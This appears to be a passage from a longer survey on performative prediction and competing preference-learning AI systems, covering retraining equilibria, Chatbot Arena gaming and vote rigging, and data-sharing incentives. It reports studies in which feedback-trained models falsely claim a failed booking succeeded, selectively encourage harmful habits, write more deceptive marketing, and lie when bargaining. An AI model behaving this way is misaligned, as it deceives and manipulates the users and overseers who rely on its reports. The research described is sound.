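In a constructed example, an assistant learns what share of people prefer a brief answer to a long one. If it never gave brief answers, that share would be 0.3. People get used to what they see, so if a fraction a of its answers is brief, the measured share is 0.3 + 0.2a. After each measurement, the assistant sets a to the measured share. Starting from a = 0.3, it measures 0.36, then 0.372, then 0.3744, and settles at the stable point, 0.375.

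The optimal model differs slightly from the stable one. If each person's choice is scored as 1 for brief and 0 for long, and the loss is the squared difference between the choice and a, the expected loss is lowest at a = 0.333. The assistant estimates the average less accurately there, but it pushes people a little further from an even split, which makes their choices easier to predict. The loss falls only from 0.2344 to 0.2333. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example with a biased coin, in which the optimal model makes the coin more biased than the stable model does.

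### Several learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) extends the model to n learners, so the data that learner i sees depend on all the deployed models a = (a₁, …, aₙ). For example, navigation apps each forecast travel times, and the routes they recommend jointly determine how long journeys take.

With several learners, the two properties become two kinds of equilibrium. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each learner has the best model for its current data, so retraining would not change any of the models. In a Nash equilibrium, no learner could do better by switching to a different model, even after accounting for how the switch would change the data.

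Narang and colleagues show the difference by splitting the derivative of learner i's expected loss into two terms, Pᵢ + Qᵢ. Pᵢ is the effect of changing the model while the data stay fixed. Qᵢ is the effect of the resulting change in the data, which ordinary retraining ignores. With convex losses, a stable equilibrium requires Pᵢ = 0 for every learner. A Nash equilibrium away from the edge of the permitted range requires Pᵢ + Qᵢ = 0.

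Now add a second assistant to the constructed example, with the same influence as the first. The measured preference becomes

0.3 + 0.2a₁ + 0.2a₂.

If both start at 0.3, they measure 0.42, then 0.468, then 0.4872, and settle at 0.5. Neither company has tried to influence anyone, but half of the people now choose brief answers, whereas 30% would without any influence. Both assistants would pass a test of accuracy, because they estimate the current average exactly. The formula doesn't distinguish people who have come to like brevity from people who choose it out of habit. In either case, a learner that assumes fixed preferences would conclude that half of the people had always preferred brief answers.

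The table adds a third assistant and compares the two equilibria, again with a score of 1 or 0 for each person's choice.

| Assistants | Stable estimate | Measured preference there | Nash estimate | Measured preference there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.333 | 0.367 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9 |

In this example Qᵢ = 0.2(1 − 2aᵢ). This is zero at aᵢ = 0.5, so the two equilibria coincide when there are two assistants. With three, Qᵢ is negative at the stable point, so each assistant can lower its loss by raising its estimate. At the Nash equilibrium all three give only brief answers, and 90 per cent of people choose them. The loss per person falls from 0.1875 to 0.1. Each assistant now predicts better, but the measured preference is three times its uninfluenced value.

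Narang and colleagues suggest, in their discussion of future work, that a government could constrain recommendation platforms so that they don't manipulate users' preferences to make prediction easier.

The drift grows with the assistants' total influence, which does not necessarily increase when more assistants are added. If a third assistant only took users from the other two, their total influence might stay at 0.4 and the measured preference at 0.5.

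### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining by one learner converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex. It curves upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ, so there is always one clearly best model.
- The loss is smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or in a data point.
- The data respond weakly. A unit of change in the model moves the data distribution by at most ε, and ε is less than γ/β.

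Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the one-assistant example, this factor is 0.2, and the distance shrinks from 0.075 to 0.015 to 0.003.

For several learners, Narang and colleagues combine the individual factors into one number,

ρ = √( (ε₁β₁/γ)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γ)² ),

where εᵢ measures how strongly learner i's data respond to a change in all the models together. If ρ is less than 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and retraining approaches it by at least a factor of ρ per round. In the constructed example ρ works out at 0.2n, which is 0.4 for two assistants.

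Convergence is weak evidence that the result reflects what people originally wanted. With four assistants, ρ is 0.8, so the guarantee still holds. The formula would settle at 1.5, but a share cannot exceed 1, so the process stops when everyone chooses brief answers. With five assistants, ρ is 1, and without that ceiling the estimate would keep rising by 0.3 every round.

When the conditions fail, retraining may never settle. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which every outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. No stable point exists, and retraining alternates between 0 and 1. In another example, the loss is linear and therefore not strongly convex, and the model jumps between 1 and −1 however weakly the data depend on the model.

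Abrupt responses of the first type occur in practice. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites data from Wisconsin public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff can receive extra help. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. An assistant that switched to brief answers for every user above some threshold could cause a similar jump in its own data.

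Even where a stable point exists, it may be hard to find. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that finding one becomes PPAD-hard when ρ is only slightly above 1. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method.

The speed of updating also matters. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies n predictors of the same outcome. Each prediction pushes the outcome in the opposite direction, as when a forecast of congestion sends drivers to other roads. (In the constructed example, the estimate pushes the outcome in the same direction.) In each round, every predictor moves its model part of the way towards a better fit, and a learning rate η sets the size of the step.

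Piliouras and Yu prove that for given levels of influence, and under some technical conditions, the predictors converge to the stable point if their learning rates are small enough. In their setting, this point also minimises the predictors' total loss. They then fix a common learning rate and prove, for a version with two features, that the process becomes chaotic once the predictors' total influence L passes a threshold. Chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate.

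In their simulation the stable value is 0.7. The model reached it when the learning rate η was small, but moved chaotically with η = 0.05 and L = 14. An L of 14 means that if every predictor raises its forecast by one unit, the outcome falls by 14, which is much more than assistants are likely to shift anyone's taste in answers. But the behaviour in this simulation depends only on the product η(1 + L), so the same chaos would appear with η = 0.5 and L = 0.5, or with η = 0.75 and a predictor that has no influence (L = 0). The chaos comes from overshooting, and each additional predictor makes overshooting more likely at a learning rate that was previously safe.

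One remedy is to retrain on older data as well as the latest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that using data from earlier rounds leads to a stable point in a broader class of problems than using only the latest data. In the example that alternates between 0 and 1, a learner that fits all its past data approaches one half.

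Farina and Perdomo make no assumptions about how people respond. They use a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss becomes, over time, no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. They prove that if the learner picks at random from all the models such an algorithm has produced over T rounds, this mixture is stable up to an error of at most the total regret divided by T. This means that no single model would have done better by more than this error on the data that the mixture produced. Ordinary gradient descent is a no-regret algorithm if the losses are convex, and the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. They avoid the hardness result because they don't try to find a single stable model.

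The proof also works for several learners with little change. But the guarantee is for a joint distribution over all the learners' models, so it would not automatically cover companies that each picked an old version independently. As with stability in general, the learners have no reason to retrain, even though the measured preference may have moved far from 0.3.

These results cover only some of the systems in use. Companies commonly fit the reward in RLHF with a logarithmic loss, and Farina and Perdomo note that this loss is not strongly convex for every data point. Their method can handle it for simple models with bounded parameters. The losses of large neural networks are not convex, so none of these convergence theorems guarantees that several chat assistants with the same raters will settle.

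### Drift and strategy

In the two-assistant example the measured preference drifts to 0.5 although each assistant only matches its answers to its data. Suppose the first company can produce brief answers more cheaply than its rival and would like the whole market to want them. It makes 90 per cent of its answers brief, whatever its data show. The second assistant keeps retraining and settles at 0.6, because

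0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.6.

This gives the first assistant a prediction error of 0.3, because 90 per cent of its answers are brief while only 60 per cent of the public want brief answers. If the company cared only about accuracy, it would deploy 0.5 and estimate the average without error.

Whether the strategy benefits the company depends on how much it values the change. Suppose the company gains b per unit of increase in the measured preference and loses the square of the prediction error. Deploying 0.9 raises the measured preference by 0.1 and produces a loss of 0.09, so it beats deploying 0.5 only if b is greater than 0.9. Deploying 0.6 raises the measured preference by just 0.025, but the loss is only about 0.0056, so it beats deploying 0.5 if b is greater than 0.225. The best choice is a₁ = 0.5 + 2b/9, up to a maximum of 1. Some exaggeration is therefore worthwhile for any positive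 b, because a small error produces very little loss.

The second assistant has no prediction error at 0.6, so its maker has no sign that anything is wrong. The assistant is no worse off by its own measure, and the loss falls on its users who would otherwise have wanted longer answers. Someone who could compare the first company's data with its deployed model would see a lasting gap of 0.3. Unintended drift leaves no such gap once the assistants have settled.

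Under this strategy, the first company also chooses its model knowing that the second assistant will retrain in response. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to an action and the other then reacts. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each learner takes the others' models as given.

To plan such a move, a company has to know how strongly people respond to its model. Narang and colleagues describe a method in which each learner adds random noise to its deployed model and estimates its influence from the resulting changes in the data. A preference learner that used this method would be experimenting on its users. If the first assistant moved from 0.5 to 0.6, the measured preference would rise to 0.52 at once, and to 0.525 after the second assistant retrained.

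In the formula, the effect lasts only while the company keeps exaggerating. If the first assistant went back to matching its data, both would return to 0.5. But if people's habits persisted, the company could exaggerate for a while, stop, and keep some of the benefit.

Narang and colleagues tested what happens when players differ in how much of this feedback they consider. They simulated two ride-hailing platforms that set prices at eleven locations, using public data on Uber and Lyft in Boston. They assumed that a 50 per cent increase in price cuts demand by 75 per cent, because the data did not include customers' responses to price changes. When one platform ignored the feedback entirely, the platform that modelled it earned more than it would have at the Nash equilibrium. When a platform considered its own effect but ignored its rival's, both platforms earned less than they would have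 at the Nash equilibrium.

The simulation suggests that acting strategically helps most against a rival that simply retrains, as the second assistant does. It is about prices and relies on an assumed response, so it doesn't show how much an assistant could gain.

### Competition for users

In the settings discussed so far, all the assistants learn from the same people. But companies also compete for users, who bring data. *Competing AI* and *Emergent specialization* examine markets in which a learner's performance affects whose data it gets.

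*Competing AI* (2020) compares a single predictor with two that compete. It assumes that predictors improve with more data, and that when one of the two gains data, the other must lose some. Competition therefore makes the predictors less accurate, but it also lets users choose the predictor that is right. The users' average accuracy is higher with two predictors if this choice raises it by more than dividing the data lowers it.

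For example, suppose a single predictor with all the data is right 80 per cent of the time, while two competing predictors are each right 70 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. Both are right in 49 per cent of cases, and exactly one is right in 42 per cent. If users pick the right one with probability q in the latter cases, their average accuracy is 0.49 + 0.42q. This exceeds 0.8 only if q is above about 0.74, so users who can't tell which predictor is right would be worse off with two.

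*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) studies what happens when groups of users shift towards the learners that serve them better, while each learner retrains on its current users. Under one rule it considers, users divide themselves among learners in inverse proportion to the errors they experience.

In a constructed example, this rule separates two equally large groups that use two assistants. The first group wants brief answers 10 per cent of the time and the second group 90 per cent. Assistant 1 starts with 60 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second, and assistant 2 has the rest. Assistant 1 therefore learns an average of 0.42 and assistant 2 an average of 0.58. The first group is slightly better off with assistant 1, so more of its members move there, and assistant 1's estimate gets closer to what they want. If the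 error is the squared difference between an assistant's estimate and what a group wants, assistant 1's share of the first group rises from 60 per cent to 69, 84, 96 and then almost 100 per cent. The second group moves to assistant 2 at the same rate.

If both groups had divided exactly evenly, both assistants would have learned 0.5 and nobody would have had a reason to move, but any small imbalance grows. The final division suits the users because each group has an assistant that has learned its preferences.

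It suits other learners much less well. In Assistant 1's data, the share who want brief answers is 0.1, although the average for everyone is 0.5. A third company that trained on these data would badly misjudge half the population, even if nobody had falsified an entry. Assistant 1 would also serve a newcomer from the second group badly.

Loyal users make the division less complete. *Emergent specialization* includes a case where 20 per cent of a group stays with one learner however well or badly it performs. If a fifth of the second group always stayed with assistant 1, that assistant would learn an average of 0.23, which would be somewhat wrong for the first group and very wrong for the loyal users.

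A learner's existing users may also be a poor guide to how well it would serve everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove limits on how well a model generalises when its predictions affect its current users, its potential users or both. In the worst case, current users act as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on its current users' data but fails elsewhere. They also find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

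Companies can also act strategically by competing for users, since a company that attracts users with a free service keeps their data from its rivals. In the example with two groups, assistant 1's maker could pay members of the second group to stay, but this would make its model less accurate for the first group.

### Models that train on each other's text

Language models can also affect each other without people in between, because they train on web text that other models wrote. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) addresses this case. A constructed example shows one reason for concern. Suppose one model gives brief answers 20 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and each retrains on an equal mix of its own text and the other's. If they copy the mix faithfully, both will give brief answers 40 per cent of the time after one round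 and stay at that rate, regardless of what people want.

Fresh human data would move the models back towards the human rate. If a quarter of the training text came from people who write briefly 30 per cent of the time, each round would remove a quarter of the remaining gap, taking the models from 40 per cent to 37.5 and then to about 35.6. This works only if the people's own rate stays at 30 per cent, and it would drift if they picked up the models' habits.

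## What has been observed in language models and rating platforms

Researchers have measured how much developers gain by fitting their models to human votes, and how much more deceptive models become when they train for approval. These measurements provide much less evidence about the theory's further step, in which one learner changes the feedback another learns from.

### Many developers, one pool of votes

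Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, resembles the setting in which many learners draw on the same people. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The platform ranks the models by these votes and shares prompts and votes with developers, who can use them to improve their models.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that it beats model j with probability

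P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

The platform converts these strengths into scores like the Elo ratings of chess players. On the Elo scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64 per cent of their contests, and a model with an 11-point lead about 52 per cent.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They found that developers could test several versions of an unreleased model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. They conclude that only some developers knew they could do this.

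LMArena's organisers dispute this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They say their policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. They also say they tested nine unreleased models in 2025 for Cohere, which employs several of the paper's authors. Cohere competes on the leaderboard, as the authors disclose.

A developer who publishes the best of several scores can gain because one version pleases voters more than the others, or because it received favourable votes by chance. Singh and colleagues isolated the effect of chance by submitting two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are 95 per cent margins, two identical copies will differ by about 12 points on average, and the higher score will overstate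 the model's strength by about 6. The best of 27 identical copies would overstate it by about 21.

They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models ranked between them, although the two scores' margins of error overlap too.

LMArena estimates that luck adds about 11 points to a score after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expects this gain to vanish as new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, reporting about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objects that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions' scores vary. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note, makes the same objection and adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between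 versions. It also argues that part of a benchmark's purpose is to help developers find their best model.

LMArena is probably right about luck, because a few thousand new votes will remove most of its effect. But a version that voters really prefer will keep its lead, and a developer who can test 27 versions learns more about voters' preferences than one who tests only one. Meta's Llama 4 is an example. Willison (2025) quotes the platform's statement that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. According to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the developer with 27 private versions then took second place on the leaderboard.

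Fitting a model to these voters helps other people only if they share the voters' tastes. Singh and colleagues note that the voters are disproportionately software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions concerned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. A company that wants to serve schools or hospitals could learn the wrong preferences from these votes even if every vote is sincere.

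### What access to the votes is worth

Singh and colleagues estimate each developer's share of the platform's data from the number of contests its models took part in. OpenAI received 20.4 per cent and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 per cent, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9 per cent. LMArena objected that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent, and said the true figure was 40.9 per cent. The paper's two figures for open models add up to 38.6 per cent, so the two sides disagree mostly about which models to call open.

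Developers get more data if they enter more versions. When Cohere went from one version to three, its share of the platform's prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. The platform also showed some models far more often than others. On one day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34 per cent of all contests, while no model from Reka, a smaller company, ever exceeded 3.3 per cent.

To measure how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the proportion of training examples that came from the platform. They tested each version on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the platform, and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to judge whether its answers were better than those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta model of similar size. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

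| Training examples from the platform | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge declined slightly. LMArena replied that no human voted in this experiment and that a fixed set of 500 prompts does not represent the live platform. This is a fair reason to doubt the size of the gain, but its direction is easier to believe because rankings on ArenaHard agree closely with those from human votes. Some of the gain may still come from familiar questions. LMArena users repeated 7.3 per cent of the December 2024 prompts word for word in January 2025, and a model can answer those better without learning anything about preferences.

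The experiment supports an assumption in the theory of competing predictors that data from a group of people make a learner better at pleasing that group. If so, a developer has a reason to collect as many votes as it can and keep them from its rivals. The audit found unequal access, but the platform's rules and capacity could produce this even if no developer planned it.

Anyone who can cast dishonest votes can harm a rival more directly. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimates that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the platform had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) puts the number in the hundreds, based on experiments with about 1.7 million past votes. When the first study appeared, the platform already had bot protection, limits on how fast a visitor could vote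 and a system for detecting malicious users, and its developers were adding a login and a CAPTCHA. Both studies measured changes in rank and did not test what a model trained on the dishonest votes would learn.

The platform has since changed some of its rules. Under an earlier version, *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena shared an unreleased model's rating and up to 20 per cent of the votes with its developer. Under LMArena's September 2025 rules, a model that voters tested before its release has only a preliminary score until enough new votes arrive. By April 2026, the platform, now called Arena, typically gave public models equal chances of appearing in a contest, with adjustments such as extra appearances for new and leading models. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* states that once a public model's test begins, nobody can stop it and the platform will release the score.

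These changes deal with luck and unequal exposure. Developers can still test unreleased models anonymously, but Singh and colleagues wanted the platform to publish every score, including those from private tests. Willison had complained that the platform's first reply did not address this point, which matters because a developer that can hide its failures has a strong incentive to game the ranking. In a message to its users, LMArena instead welcomed the way testing and data help models "optimize for millions of real people's preferences".

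Chatbot Arena's votes could also be used to look for performative drift, in which deployed models change the tastes that later models learn, but changes in who visits the site make it hard to identify. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A shift in the average vote over those months could mean that models changed people's tastes or that different people were voting. The audit by Singh and colleagues covered scores, access and rankings, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

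### Training models to win approval

A developer can also raise its model's ratings by training it on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes experiments that trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct over several rounds on a simulated thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, a user asks the model to book a flight and the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and gives a poor rating if the model admits it. The model learned to claim it had made the booking, or to cast doubt on whether the trip was a good idea.

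In another setting, the model played a therapist to simulated users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits. When all the users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to give it. Even when only 2 per cent did and the rest gave better ratings to sound advice, the model learned to recognise the 2 per cent from cues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else.

The researchers tried two remedies, mixing safety examples into the training and having another model filter out problematic conversations. Both helped in some settings but failed in others, and sometimes the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

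These results support the theory of feedback tampering, in which a learner manipulates its own teacher. They also suggest how the damage could spread to a second company that trained on the same ratings, although the experiments included no second learner. With only 2 per cent of users affected, the average rating would look almost normal, but a system that learned each user's preferences separately would infer that those users benefit from harmful advice. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites the manipulation of labelling systems as a familiar example of how AI systems exploit loopholes.

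El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied competition for an audience rather than for a single user's rating. They trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two messages. Twenty readers simulated by GPT-4o-mini gave their thoughts and chose the message they preferred. One training method reinforced the majority's choice. Another, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the readers' thoughts.

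El and Zou then had simulated readers compare the trained model's messages with those of the original model. They used GPT-4o to look for harmful content, such as claims that contradicted the product description or news article. The summary of their paper reports 6.3 per cent more sales and a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The table pairs each gain with the harm from the same run, using results for the text feedback method. A gain of 5 points means readers preferred the trained model's message 55 per cent of the time.

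| Task | Model | Gain, in percentage points | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

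Deception increased in five of the six runs and fell in the sixth. Some of the relative increases are large only because the starting rates were so low. In sales, Qwen's rate rose by 40 per cent, which amounts to about four more deceptive pitches among the 1,024 products tested, and its sales barely rose. The evidence is clearest for Qwen's social media posts, where the number of deceptive posts rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, along with the largest gain in readers.

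The pattern was weaker when El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated readers described by age, income and education instead of by a biography. Populist language and misleading sales pitches again increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly the share the simulation had predicted. This is good evidence that the training made the descriptions more persuasive. It does not show whether customers who checked the claims would have penalised the false ones. El and Zou mention that real users can draw on outside knowledge to check claims.

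El and Zou attribute the rise in deception to competition. Their design doesn't isolate that cause, because the two messages that readers compare during training come from the same model. A company with no rivals could train its model the same way. The experiment does support the more general claim that a learner can win people's approval by misleading them.

One of their examples shows how this could also mislead another learner. The trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. Suppose the case is really hard plastic, and a rival's system learns from its true specification and its sales but not from the advertisement. If customers buy the case because of the false claim, the system would wrongly infer that they like hard plastic. Karl's assistant made the same kind of mistake when Ruth's assistant cooled the flat. El and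 Zou did not include a second system that learned from the purchases.

Models might also pass traits to each other without a human in between. El and Zou mention a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues on "subliminal learning", in which one language model passes behavioural traits to another through hidden signals in data. This changes the second model directly and leaves human ratings as they were, so it isn't evidence that one learner distorts the feedback another receives.

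### Manipulation in six environments

If some models were reliably honest, people could reduce these risks by choosing one of them. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested whether a model's behaviour in one setting predicts its behaviour in another. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, through 13,590 scenarios in six environments. They varied whether the instructions forbade or allowed manipulation, how much the model stood to gain, and how hard the task was without manipulation.

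Two of the environments resemble channels in the theory of preference learners. In one, the bargaining environment, two agents split 100 tokens in proportion to the values they state. If both value the tokens at 10 and say so, each gets 50, but an agent that claims 30 while the other stays honest gets 75. This is a false report of preferences, like those in the thermostat game. Zaman and colleagues counted any overstatement of more than 10 per cent as a lie and penalised it in some scenarios. When the penalty made every lie unprofitable, five of the six models almost stopped lying, but Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed.

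The other environment is a public-goods game, which tests free-riding. In each round, every agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to a common fund, which grows and is then split equally among all agents. The instructions had the largest effect here. Grok 4 contributed all its tokens when the instructions forbade manipulation and kept 96 per cent of them when the instructions allowed it. Describing the stakes as higher without changing the payoffs had much less effect. Zaman and colleagues found the same in three other environments, and concluded that an incentive reliably influences a model only if it changes the actual payoff.

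Zaman and colleagues ranked the models by how often they manipulated when the instructions allowed it, and the rankings hardly carried over from one environment to another. Across the ten pairs of the first five environments, the average correlation between rankings was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and −1 opposite ones. Four of the pairs had negative correlations. For instance, the model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product.

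Zaman and colleagues conclude that manipulation is not a stable trait of a model. With only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and none of the ten correlations did, positive or negative. The data therefore show no sign of a general tendency to manipulate, though a moderate one could have gone undetected. This is enough reason not to approve a model for one task on the basis of its good behaviour in another.

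The sixth environment tested preregistered predictions. An agent sorts a product manager's email, and messages on a certain topic count against its performance under a hidden instruction from the company that deploys it. The agent therefore has to choose between the manager it serves and the company. As predicted, the wording of the instructions affected behaviour more than the number of messages on the topic did. Claude Opus 4.7 suppressed almost none of these messages. Llama suppressed about a fifth, even when instructed that the topic must never affect how it handles a message.

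The researchers prompted all six models and trained none of them on the outcomes. In the bargaining environment, each model played only against a copy of itself. The results therefore describe how models behave when they are given a conflict of interest. They can't show whether a learner would discover on its own that it gains by misleading another.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measures whether one preference learner changes the reward that another learns from the same people. Chatbot Arena has many learners and real voters, but the audit did not track the voters' tastes. The training experiments show models learning to mislead their raters, with no other system learning from those raters. The evaluation by Zaman and colleagues has several agents with conflicting interests, but none infers a person's preferences from behaviour. The vaccine game, in which a learner silences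 a rival's teacher, remains a theoretical example.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether company A's assistant changes what company B's model learns. They could randomly divide raters into two groups and give one group A's assistant for several weeks. Everyone would then rate answers from B's model, and the researchers would fit a separate reward for that model to each group's ratings. A reliable difference between the two rewards would mean that A's assistant had this effect.

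The number of raters does not have to be large. Suppose using the assistant raises the share of people who prefer brief answers from 30 to 36 per cent, as in the first round of the constructed example of performative drift. With one rating per person, about 960 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change at the 5 per cent level.

Such a result would show influence, but that influence could be a side effect. To test for a strategic motive, the researchers would have to train two versions of A's assistant, one whose reward depends on what B's model later does and one whose reward does not. If the first version shifted people's ratings further in the direction that benefits A, it would have learned to manipulate what B's model learns.

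## Free-riding on and falsifying shared data

Finding out what people want takes their time and usually costs money. Learners that need the same information can save both by pooling what they collect, because any number of them can copy an answer once a person has given it. But an hour that a rater spends on one learner's questions is no longer available to the others.

A learner can therefore gain by overstating how much it needs people's help, as well as by collecting too little data or inventing contributions. Research on these problems comes from economics and from federated learning, in which organisations train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The theorems cover agents that estimate an average or fit a model, so they apply to preference learners that do the same, but none is about assistance games.

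Preference data can also be hard to reuse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) identifies the main difficulties with such data as the cost of collecting them and the need for judgements of outputs from the model being trained. A company therefore gains less from ratings of another company's answers than from ratings of its own, which reduces the incentive to free-ride. Facts about the people themselves, such as how many like brief answers, are easier to share.

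### Too little data

Suppose four learners all want to estimate an average preference, such as how warm people like a room. If individual answers have a variance of 1, the average of N answers has an expected squared error of 1/N. A learner's loss is this error plus 0.01 for each answer it collects.

A learner that works alone and collects n answers has a cost of 1/n + 0.01n. One more answer reduces the error by about 1/n², so collecting more is worthwhile until 1/n² falls to 0.01, at n = 10. The error is then 0.1 and the answers cost 0.1, so four such learners have a joint cost of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8.

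If the four learners pool their data, each has an error of 1/N, where N is the total number of answers. But a learner that collects one more answer still pays 0.01 for it and considers only the reduction in its own error, 1/N². Collection therefore stops when the pool contains 10 answers, the number that each would have collected alone. The four errors add up to 0.4 and the answers cost 0.1, so the joint cost is 0.5.

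Each answer helps all four learners, so one more answer is worth 4/N² to the group. This falls to 0.01, the cost of an answer, at N = 20, which is therefore the best total. The errors then add up to 4/20 = 0.2 and the answers cost 0.2, for a joint cost of 0.4.

An agreement to collect five answers each would not last. A learner that keeps to it has a loss of 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. If it collects nothing while the others keep to the agreement, its loss is 1/15, or about 0.067. This lowers its own loss by 0.033 but raises the combined loss of the other three by 0.05.

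*Mechanism Design for Collaborative Normal Mean Estimation* (Chen, Zhu and Kandasamy, 2023) derives these quantities for any number of learners m. Under plain pooling, the joint cost is (m + 1)/(2√m) times the minimum, which is 1.25 times for four learners and 2.6 times for 25. The ratio is higher for 25 learners because together they should collect 50 answers but still collect only 10.

When learners have different costs, the one with the lowest cost collects all the data. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, prove this for the standard federated scheme, in which everyone receives a model trained on all the data, and call it catastrophic free-riding. Suppose one learner pays 0.01 per answer and the others pay 0.04. Once the first has collected its 10 answers, another is worth only 0.01 to any of the others, so they collect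 none. Karimireddy and colleagues also show that if a task is too expensive for every learner alone, nobody collects any data under plain pooling either.

### Paying with accuracy

Karimireddy and colleagues propose to make the accuracy of the model that a learner receives depend on how much data it contributes. They call this accuracy shaping. The rule for each learner has three stages:

1. Up to the amount that the learner would have collected alone, it receives a model trained only on its own data.
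2. Beyond that amount, each further data point earns it an improvement in accuracy worth very slightly more than the point costs.
3. Once this improvement reaches the accuracy of a model trained on everyone's data, the learner receives that model.

They prove that the rule has a single Nash equilibrium if the learners' costs are public or verifiable. At that equilibrium, every learner contributes up to the third stage and the threat of a worse model is never carried out. No other rule that learners would willingly accept collects more data. If costs are private, the coordinator can still induce learners to reveal them, but only by collecting less data.

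In the four-learner example, each learner would collect about 18.7 answers, making 75 in total. Its error would fall to 0.013, but its answers would cost 0.187. Each learner's total cost would therefore still be 0.2 and the joint cost 0.8, the same as without sharing. This follows from a theorem in the paper, which shows that under this rule the whole benefit of cooperation goes into collecting more data. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that the benefit goes to the people who use the models. That is a reasonable aim for self-driving cars, their main example, but it is less attractive when the data are answers from people with limited patience, who would have to answer 75 questions when 20 would minimise the joint cost.

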